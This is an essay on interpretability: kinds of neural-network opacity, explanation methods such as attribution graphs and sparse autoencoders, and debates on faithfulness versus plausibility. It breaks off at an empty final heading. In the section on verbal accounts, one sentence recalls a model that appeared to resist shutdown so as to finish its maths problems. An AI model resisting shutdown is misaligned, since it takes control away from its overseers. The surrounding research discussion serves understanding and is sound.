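# How to judge partial explanations of deep neural networks

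## What "black box" means when said of a deep network

A deep neural network is usually called a black box because a person can observe its outputs without understanding how it produces them. The network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. These networks write text, label photographs and score loan applications. Engineers write the outline of the program, and an automatic process called training sets the internal numbers that largely determine its output. Since nobody chose those numbers one at a time, nobody can readily say what they are for.

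Researchers have built many methods that explain part of what a network does, but none that explains a large network completely. The resulting partial explanations cover only some inputs, components or levels of description, or only part of a behaviour. Whether to accept one depends on what the person receiving it did not understand, and people use "black box" for at least four different complaints.

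### Inside a network

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a network. Each application becomes a short list of numbers, the input: a debt ratio, a count of late payments, the age of the oldest account in years. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define a neuron as a small function that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed activation function $\sigma$ to the result:

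$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $w_i$ are the weights, and $a$ is the neuron's activation for this applicant. If the applicant has a debt ratio of 0.6, two late payments and a four-year-old account, and the weights are 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3 with a bias of −1, the sum is 0.9 + 1.6 − 1.2 − 1 = 0.3. A common choice of $\sigma$ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is 0.3. The next applicant gets a different activation from the same weights.

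Neurons sit side by side in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. A network with more than one layer between input and output counts as deep. Most language models, the networks that write text, have a more elaborate design, the transformer. As Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out, a transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a long list of numbers, and adds to that list at every layer:

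$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and $f_i^l$ comes from an ordinary block of neurons. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. At the last layer, the model converts this total into a probability for every possible next token.

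To train a network, engineers start with roughly random weights and choose a loss function, such as the squared loss $(y - f_w(x))^2$, which measures how far an output is from the right answer. They then apply the update $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$ many times. Each update moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss $L$ on the training data, and the constant $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Finally, they test the network on examples they held back from training. No step in this procedure selects for weights that a person could understand.

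So a reader of the bank's network can know exactly how the 0.3 was calculated and still not know what it represents. With three labelled inputs, one might guess "trouble with repayments". But a neuron ten layers further in takes its inputs from thousands of other unlabelled neurons, and guessing no longer works. Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of networks, said in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that networks are "only kind of a black box", because every number and operation can be inspected and only the meaning is missing. He compared this to having a record of every neuron's activity and every connection in a brain, which neuroscientists would very much like to have.

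### Four complaints under one name

Sometimes a system is a black box only because its owner will not show anyone the program. Opacity is the lack of understanding that makes a system a black box. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper about simulations of the black hole Sagittarius A\*, counts restricted access among the sources of opacity unrelated to the nature of the model, and notes that a system may be opaque to some users and not to others. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases where experts understand the system well enough but users and the people whose data go in do not. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on machine learning, a standard reference in this literature, separates secrecy and lack of technical skill from a third kind of opacity that remains when both are removed. Because disclosure can remove secrecy and teaching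 can remedy lack of skill, the philosopher Kathleen Creel sets both aside in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* and considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access.

A deep network may be called a black box because its calculations are too long for a person to follow. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A network with a billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications for a single output, which would take about 32 years at one per second. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough inputs or a long enough list of rules also fails this test, while a compact network may pass. He also notes that a large model may need only a few steps to make a prediction. A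 balanced decision tree with a million endpoints is too big to take in, but each prediction requires only about twenty yes-or-no questions.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, had already made length and speed central to his account of computer simulation. He argued that the computations are so fast and complex that no group of humans can reproduce them in practice. Creel objects that the obstacle is the number and complexity of the steps, not their speed. Even a trivial calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but anyone can go through it afterwards.

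A different complaint concerns what the internal states stand for. Lipton uses the term decomposability for the requirement that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. Decomposability doesn't depend on the length of the computation. The three-weight neuron above takes seconds to work through, but we have no name for what its output represents. A decision tree with a million branches, each labelled with something like "diastolic blood pressure over 150", is too long to work through, even though each branch is easy to understand. Burrell, in a passage that Creel quotes, attributes the problem to a mismatch between optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and the scale at which people reason. Humphreys later introduced a separate term for deep networks, "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026)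 partly explains this opacity by saying that the quantities a network constructs for itself may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field that the data come from.

Clear labels on the inputs are not enough to make a model understandable either, because a weight can mislead even when everyone knows what its label means. In Lipton's linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

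Creel distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out (functional transparency), knowing how the code carries it out (structural transparency) and knowing what happened in a particular run, on given hardware and data (run transparency). A trained network's code may be a few pages of legible matrix multiplication, while the algorithm its weights implement remains unknown. Creel also finds this problem in climate models, where it comes from years of patches with no theoretical motivation, which have obscured what algorithm the whole model now follows. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) goes further and claims that one cannot know which algorithm a deep network implements, because the algorithm develops during training. This is too strong as a general claim. Nanda studied the weights of a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces)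 and found an algorithm built on Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. However, he does not expect anyone to achieve the same for a whole large model.

The last complaint is about training. Lipton points out that for a linear model, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. Deep learning has no such guarantee. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), however, argues that the training procedure is entirely transparent, and that students in a first course often program it themselves. Both are right, because the procedure is public but nobody can derive from it how the weights will evolve or what kind of network will result.

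Stein and Raidl call this learning opacity and treat training as a dynamical system, like a model of the weather: the weights are its state, the update rule is its law of motion and the training data are its environment. They find that training has three properties that make natural systems hard to understand, which are sensitivity to the starting values, feedback in the updates and sensitivity to the data. They conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would change how networks learn. They also list observed surprises that still need explaining, including benign overfitting, where a network fits even the errors in its training data and still predicts well, and grokking, where good performance on new examples arrives abruptly, long after the network has memorised the old ones. Their argument gives good reason to think that nobody will predict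 individual weights. It is a weaker argument against a coarser theory, since physics has reliable laws for gases even though nobody can track their molecules.

Philosophers also disagree about what opacity is. Humphreys defines a process as opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it. The process is *essentially* opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all. Both definitions make opacity relative to an agent. Alvarado (2021) replies in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some instances, including some in machine learning, do not arise from the agent's limitations at all. Claus Beisbart instead defines a method's opacity as the degree to which humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

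Someone who learns nine tenths of the relevant elements of a process still faces one that is just as opaque as before under Humphreys's strict definition, though Humphreys says in a footnote that readers can construct a definition of partial opacity for themselves. Under Beisbart's definition, the process becomes less opaque if knowing the nine tenths makes its outcomes easier to understand. Anyone who wants to compare partial explanations needs a definition like Beisbart's.

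### One credit network, three people

Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. A logistic regression model is in effect a single neuron. Suppose the bank has replaced such a model with a deep network.

An applicant whom the bank turns down can't see the model that scored her, so it is a black box to her in the plainest sense, that she has no access to it. She may still know a fair amount about how the score behaves without seeing any of the model's weights. Lipton notes that credit-seekers improve their debt ratio by asking for bigger credit lines while spending the same amount, and FICO and Experian themselves suggest guides to raising one's score.

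The bank's engineer has the whole file, so nothing in the network is secret from her. She can print every activation for the rejected applicant, change one number and run the network again. But she cannot work through the millions of multiplications by hand, and she cannot say what the 4,017th neuron in the sixth layer responds to. If a week of experiments convinces her that it responds to recent changes of job, the network has become less opaque to her only on that question.

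A learning theorist cares less about this bank's weights than about why the training recipe yields a network that judges new applicants well, and whether a second run from different random starting values would reject the same people. She could answer these questions for the old logistic regression because training leads to a unique solution, even though the applicant had no access to that model. If the bank published its deep network tomorrow, the applicant would have full access, but the theorist's questions would remain unanswered. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, a question and a level of description, and all three must be specified before we can say whether a model is a black box.

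### What the explanation methods put out

Explanation methods fall into roughly seven families, which differ primarily in the kind of explanation they produce. Some methods need only the network's inputs and outputs, while others examine its internal workings, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation is true of the model, is a separate question.

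Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on one output. For the rejected applicant, it might give +0.5 to late payments and −0.1 to account age. The simplest version uses the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as input $i$ changes. For a photograph, this produces a saliency map, which highlights the regions where a small change would affect the output most. A rationale marks a set of input parts as important without scoring them.

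A local surrogate model is a second, simpler model that approximates the network's outputs for inputs close to one case. Lipton describes the version by Ribeiro and colleagues, who fit a linear model with only a few terms. The bank would get a short formula, based on debt ratio and late payments, that approximates the network's scores for people very similar to this applicant.

A counterfactual explanation pairs a changed input with the different output it produces. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's debt ratio had been 0.4 instead of 0.6. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on philosophy, cognitive science and the social sciences to support the view that why-questions call for contrastive answers, meaning answers that explain why one thing happened rather than another.

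To build a concept probe, a researcher collects activations from cases where a concept is present and cases where it is absent, then fits a simple classifier to tell them apart. Nanda's team did this with harmful and harmless prompts to a language model. A linear classifier gives a direction $v$ in activation space and a score $v \cdot a + c$ that measures how strongly the concept registers in any new activation $a$.

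The next family addresses a problem with the obvious approach of reading a network neuron by neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One possible reason is superposition, which means that the network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as "animal" or "has four legs" for the token "dog". Nanda speaks of millions of concepts compressed into lists of perhaps 10,000 numbers. In 2026, researchers again disputed how far large language models can be read neuron by neuron.

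Two neurons and three features are enough to show how this can work. Treat the two activations as coordinates in a plane and give each feature its own direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The first neuron takes part in representing all three features, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Readings along the feature directions separate the features cleanly as long as only one occurs at a time. If only $d_1$ is active, the reading along $d_1$ is 1 and the readings along the other two are −½, which a function that cuts off negative values removes. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are active together, the reading along each is only ½. The scheme therefore loses more information the more often features occur together.

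A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network meant to recover such directions. It approximates an activation list $a$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, $a \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$, where almost all the $z_j$ are zero. It produces the dictionary, whose entries people then try to name, and, for each input, a short list of the active entries and their strengths.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that its proposers claim carries out a particular behaviour. It is presented as a diagram. Rai and colleagues show a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated text. Given "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the model has split the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", one head records that "urs" followed "D" the first time, and the other uses that record to make "urs" the likely next token. Researchers look for circuits by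 intervening on the network. In ablation, they remove a component or replace its value and observe how the output changes. In activation patching, they might run the model on a question about Babe Ruth, insert activations from a run about Michael Jordan into one chunk, and check whether the answer changes from baseball to basketball.

The model's own verbal account comes last, and it is ordinary prose. Lipton describes an early form in which a second network, trained on human players' explanations, put a game-playing system's strategy into words. Current language models usually produce the account themselves, as a chain of thought, which is the working they write out before an answer. In Robert Wiblin's write-up of the interview, Nanda recalls a model that appeared to resist being shut down. A colleague read its chain of thought, where the stated reason was that a shutdown would leave its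 ten maths problems unfinished.

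## Partial explanations and complete ones

A complete mechanistic explanation of a network would give the role of every component, on every input, at a level of description that a person can follow. The last requirement makes the task hard. Without it, the weights and the formulas that use them would be enough, since together they determine every output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the "straightforward explanation", a record of every calculation a network makes on one input. Such a record exists for any network and amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. For a large network, it would be far too long to read. Each input would also need its own record, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token texts.

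A complete explanation therefore has to compress what it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and not depend on the number of inputs. Nanda's account of the small network trained on modular addition comes close to meeting this standard, because the same few trigonometric identities apply to every pair of numbers.

Nobody has a complete explanation of a large language model. Many neurons are polysemantic, so researchers have to find better units before they can say what any unit does, and they need a great many of them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used 30 million learned features to reconstruct part of the activity of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a normalised error of 21.7%. A model may also use concepts that no person could understand. Ayonrinde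 and Jaburi conjecture that few or none of these "alien concepts" matter to a model's behaviour, but they offer no argument for this and leave the question to future work. It is therefore an open question whether a complete explanation of a large network is possible even in principle.

### Five ways to be partial

An explanation may cover only some inputs. A short formula fitted to applicants like the one the bank rejected may be badly wrong about a retired millionaire. This does no harm if the formula comes with a statement of which applicants it covers.

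An explanation may also cover only some of a network's components, such as the attention heads but not the blocks of neurons. Even an explanation of the whole network can be partial, because people mostly use a larger system built around it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that mechanistic interpretability researchers have settled on explaining the model alone, while a chatbot may add tools, elaborate prompting or several models working together.

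Explanations also differ in their level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing an information-processing machine: the goal of the computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and their physical implementation. For the bank's network, "it estimates the risk of default" belongs to the first level and a list of matrix multiplications belongs to the last. Both descriptions can be correct while the algorithm remains unknown.

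An explanation may not tell someone why a network gave one answer rather than another. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Either map may correctly show which part of the picture the network uses as evidence, but neither explains why the network answered husky rather than flute. Rudin adds that researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't notice the problem.

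Finally, an explanation may account for only a share of the effect. Suppose a typical applicant scores 70, the rejected applicant scores 40, and an explanation attributes 18 points of the gap to late payments and 6 to the debt ratio. It then accounts for 24 of 30 points, or 80%. This figure would change if we compared the rejected applicant with one who barely passed. It also assumes that the contributions add up, which they may not if the inputs interact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. They add, crediting Nora Belrose, that one also has to choose the metric that defines precision. A claim to have explained 80% of an effect is therefore incomplete without both the baseline and the metric.

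An explanation can be partial in some of these ways and complete in others. The straightforward explanation covers every component and the whole effect, but only for one input and at a level nobody can follow.

### Whether a partial explanation must be wrong

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against relying on explanations of black boxes in decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. By an explanation she means a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the behaviour of the first. Her argument has four steps:

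1. An explanation completely faithful to the model would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. Any simpler explanation is therefore wrong about the model somewhere.
3. People who cannot know whether an explanation is correct cannot trust it, and so cannot trust the model it explains.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use models that people can understand directly.

The first step holds for descriptions that can replace the network. If a short formula gave the bank's scores for every possible applicant, the bank could use the formula and delete the network. But many true descriptions can't replace what they describe. For example, "This program sorts the list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists" may be entirely true of a program, but nobody could run that sentence instead of the program.

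For the same reason, an explanation can be simpler than the model without being wrong. A claim with stated limits can be true in every case within those limits. Rudin herself gives an example. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account. That fact covers a tiny part of how COMPAS works, but a judge who knows it can consider the seriousness of the crime separately. A judge who doesn't know it may count the seriousness wrongly or not at all.

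Even an approximate formula can support an exactly true claim. Let $f$ be the network, $g$ the simpler formula and $N$ the set of applicants close to the one in question. The statement "$g$ is how the network works" is false. The following statement may be true:

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } N$$

Somebody has to establish the bound with evidence. If an engineer draws 1,000 applicants at random from $N$ and finds no violation, she can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 0.3% of $N$, but she has not shown that there are none.

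Rudin supports the step about trust with the example of an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time. Because it is wrong the other 10% of the time, she argues, people cannot trust it. These errors are less damaging than they look, at least for someone with access to both models. The bank can run the network and the formula on the same applicant, and if they disagree, it knows it has no explanation for that applicant. That is bad for the applicant but misleads no one. The more serious problem is that in the 90% of cases where the models agree, they may do so for different reasons.

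Rudin makes this point too, and it is her stronger objection. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Because of that correlation, a model that uses race can give similar predictions to one that doesn't. She proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. That would be an improvement, since a trend is a true partial claim about outputs.

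Her conclusion about high-stakes decisions also depends on there being a better alternative. One exists for predicting arrests, where a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS. She says she has not yet come across a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, though she allows that one might exist. Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as the bank's. It gives much less guidance about language models, which have no comparably simple substitute.

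### The reply from idealisation

Some philosophers accept that explanation models are false and deny that this matters. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, concedes that these models compute a different function from the original and sometimes give different outputs. He rejects the further premise that a model with both faults probably provides no significant understanding, because science is full of counterexamples. The ideal gas law,

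$$PV = nRT$$

relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount of gas $n$, with a constant $R$. It treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but a student who learns the law understands gases better than before.

An idealisation is a deliberate and useful falsehood, and Fleisher describes three benefits that help to distinguish it from a plain mistake. It makes a model simple enough to grasp. It can flag what makes no difference, as the ideal gas law does by setting the attraction between molecules to zero. It can also remove real influences so that one causal pattern stands out. For example, a standard model of food-sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which makes the long-term benefit of returning favours visible. Fleisher finds all three benefits in LIME, Ribeiro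 and colleagues' local surrogate method, which uses a linear model that gives most inputs no weight.

The comparison with the gas law is less favourable to LIME than Fleisher suggests, because physicists know what the law's falsehoods cost. The van der Waals equation corrects it with two measured constants, $a$ for the attraction between molecules and $b$ for their size:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

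For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations differ by less than half a percent. In a one-litre container, the ideal law gives a pressure about 11% too high. Anyone using the ideal law can therefore work out when it is too inaccurate to use. A person reading a LIME explanation usually has no such correction available. Flagging has the same problem. It works in physics because every competent user knows that molecules attract one another and so recognises the zero as deliberate. A loan applicant who sees a zero beside "account age" can't tell whether the input makes no difference or the linear model failed to capture its influence.

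Fleisher accepts part of this. He grants that explanation methods often disagree about which inputs matter, that some fail under deliberate attack, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He claims only that there is no objection in principle, which seems right. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, defends explanation methods against Rudin on similar grounds. She points out that science has not traditionally required strict fidelity to the truth, but she also insists on separating idealisations from deceptive explanations.

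Other philosophers of science hold that the false parts of an idealisation add only convenience, and that all the understanding comes from the true parts. If they are right, the defence from idealisation reduces to the defence from limited claims. A LIME model would be useful because it accurately describes some aspect of the network's behaviour near one input, and the user would need to know which aspect that is and how far from the input the description holds.

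### An explanation inside the model

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a trained network that performs well on new data contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on the representations it has learned. They call this the ur-explanation, and they think interpretability researchers are trying to recover it. Researchers can be right or wrong about it, which makes it possible to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's own.

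Two programs can produce the same outputs through different steps. For example, one program might compute $3(a+b)$ and another $3a+3b$. Given 2 and 5, the first gets 7 and then 21, while the second gets 6 and 15 and then 21. Either program can be used to predict the other's output exactly on every input, but it doesn't correctly describe the other's steps. ProPublica's model and COMPAS may be related similarly, except that they also start from different inputs.

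Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for the existence of ur-explanations by adapting the no-miracles argument about science. Successful predictions would be miraculous if the theories behind them were nowhere near the truth, so successful theories are probably approximately true. Networks predict new data extremely well, so their internal structure probably reflects real structure in the world. They then apply the same reasoning to researchers' explanations of networks, and conclude that an explanation that predicts a network's activations layer after layer and holds up under interventions is probably close to the ur-explanation.

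They also assert that the ur-explanation is unique, which does not follow. A network's success may show that it contains some real structure, but not that there is only one correct way to describe it. Suppose two neurons have activations $(3, 1)$. We can describe this state as 3 units of the first neuron's direction and 1 of the second's, or as 2 units of the direction $(1, 1)$ and 1 unit of $(1, -1)$, since $2(1,1) + 1(1,-1) = (3,1)$. Both descriptions match the activations exactly, so we cannot use that match to choose between them. Looking at which directions later layers respond to may help, but it is not guaranteed to leave a single candidate.

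Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness has a related weakness. The straightforward explanation, a record of every activation, satisfies it perfectly because it matches them all. Faithfulness therefore has to be combined with a requirement of compression or intelligibility, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person receiving it. They could reply that there is one underlying explanation and many useful summaries of it. But people can only use summaries, and the uniqueness of the underlying explanation doesn't help them choose between those.

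### Attribution graphs

The method that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025 is a good test of these ideas because they state much of what it leaves out. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a language model produces one token on one prompt. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their model continues with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the right initial letters, to "DAG".

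To draw such graphs, the team first train a substitute for the model's blocks of neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has a dictionary of features like a sparse autoencoder's, but it predicts what the blocks of neurons will put out, and each feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones:

$$\hat f^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l} z^k$$

Here $z^k$ is the list of feature activations at layer $k$, the matrix $W^{k \to l}$ converts them into contributions at layer $l$, and $\hat f^{\,l}$ is the prediction for the block at layer $l$. The team tested their largest substitute for an 18-layer model on prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of these prompts.

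A substitute that fails half the time cannot explain a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add an error term $e^l = f^l - \hat f^{\,l}$, equal to the difference between the real output and the prediction. They also keep the original run's values for the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and for the denominators the model uses to rescale its activity. The corrected substitute then reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt. Because the correction guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the substitute's steps are right, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that the two models may still use different mechanisms.

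With those parts fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. No arrows lead into an error term, so a path traced back to one stops there and leaves the error term unexplained.

Two scores measure how much of the graph avoids error terms. The completeness score is the share of input to the influential nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. (This differs from the completeness of a circuit, which requires that the circuit leave out nothing the model uses.) The replacement score counts only paths that avoid error terms all the way from prompt to output. One of the team's example graphs has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score is lower because influence can be lost to errors at every step of a path. If 80% of the influence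 at each step avoids errors, 64% remains after two steps and 51% after three.

Neither score covers the attention patterns, because the method takes them as given. The graph includes the information that moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. In the "DAG" example, the word "National" has hardly any influence, and the team suspect that it acts mainly through attention. The 0.80 is therefore a share of what remains after the attention patterns are fixed, not of the model's whole computation.

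The graphs lose more detail when the team make them readable. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the team prune the graphs. For one acronym, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. They then group similar features by hand into a simplified drawing. These drawings are the easiest to understand, but the team deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour the drawings account for, because they often omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate the prompt is a maths problem.

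The team checked the graphs by changing features inside the original model. On the prompt "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. More broadly, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. Changes to the corrected substitute and the original had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged considerably over further layers. These results support short stretches of a graph better than long ones. The steering experiments on particular prompts also held attention patterns fixed, so they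 could not reveal effects that pass through attention.

The graph also depends on the dictionary. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a substitute with a separate dictionary for each layer gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. It also hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues prefer the cross-layer graph, which is shorter and easier to read, but they accept that it is unfaithful to the original model if that model contains this chain.

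The team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They described their published examples as success cases. The estimate is based on the researchers' own judgement of their insight, so it does not mean that the method explains a quarter of what the model does.

Later work has made the method easier to use without removing its main gaps. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* documents circuit-tracer, an open-source package that draws the graphs for other models and still includes error terms. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a follow-up on Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, also states that its evidence is limited to short factual prompts and that it does not yet model how attention routes information.

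## Faithful explanations and merely convincing ones

An explanation is faithful to the degree that its claims about a model are true, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often fail to distinguish the two. One of their examples is a text generator trained on human explanations, like the one that put a game-playing system's strategy into words. It learns to write what people would write, but nothing in its training makes its sentences match the calculations of the model being explained.

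An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. If the bank's network really does mark people down for applying on a Sunday, a faithful explanation of a rejection is that the person applied on a Sunday, but most people would take that for a bug. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and believes it shows how the model reached the prediction.

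### What approval measures

Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia from the chest X-rays of two hospitals. One hospital treats much sicker patients, and its scanner prints a small label in the corner of every image. The label predicts pneumonia well in the training data, so the network comes to rely on it. We show doctors two saliency maps (heat maps) of the same X-ray, one highlighting the lung and the other the label. Doctors will prefer the lung map because that is where they would look, but the label map is the faithful one. Asking better doctors wouldn't help, because knowing more about lungs doesn't tell them what the network relies on.

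Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject a common substitute, in which people mark the parts of the input that justify the right answer and researchers score an explanation by its overlap with those marks. This measures agreement with what the model should have done. It works worst on the model's mistakes, where a faithful explanation may look nothing like a good argument. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model proposes an edit to its input that should change its answer. The study counts the edit as faithful if the answer does change, and separately scores its overlap with the words people marked.

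Even if an explanation helps users make better decisions, that is not evidence that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, distrust those answers and make fewer mistakes, although the highlighting never shows how the model reached its answer.

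A better test for the hospital is to cover the label, run the network again and see whether the diagnosis changes. Jacovi and Goldberg's ban on human judgement is slightly too broad here, because someone who has run this test can check a heat map against what the result shows about the network.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, so they examined the tests researchers were using and identified three assumptions behind them. They did not claim that any of these assumptions is true.

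The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The programs $3(a+b)$ and $3a+3b$ are a counterexample. They give the same output through different steps, so a method that correctly explained them differently would be judged unfaithful.

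The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers who rely on it change an input slightly, check that the output stays the same, and expect the explanation to stay the same too. But suppose the bank's network judges applicants by debt ratio if their accounts are under two years old and by late payments if their accounts are older. It could reject two nearly identical applicants for different reasons because one has a 23-month-old account and the other a 25-month-old account. The assumption is also hard to apply to language models because nobody knows which inputs count as similar. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that removing a single comma can change a model's output.

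The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps rely on it, as do tests that erase the supposedly important parts and check whether the output changes. Suppose a network rejects anyone who has either two late payments or a debt ratio above 0.5, and an applicant has both. Erasing either one alone doesn't change the rejection. A test that erases one input at a time would find that neither matters, even though the network rejected the applicant only because of them. Herrewijnen and colleagues note a similar problem with language models, which may still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses one.

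### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Researchers can usually find some input on which a method violates one of these assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg observed that many papers used such counterexamples to declare methods unfaithful. They expect this to continue because, they argue, an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". Like Rudin's argument, this one assumes too quickly that an explanation that leaves something out must also get something wrong. It is more convincing against methods that return a heat map or formula for every input, because they cannot skip the inputs they get wrong.

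Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for one model and task, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, but not for another, such as answering questions. It might also be faithful only in some region of the input space, or on a single input. The bank could then use a method for applicants with long credit histories and ignore it for everyone else. They left it to the field to develop a measure. Several now exist, but *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) still describes them as proxies, because there is no gold standard when nobody knows the model's underlying reasoning.

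### The reasons a language model states

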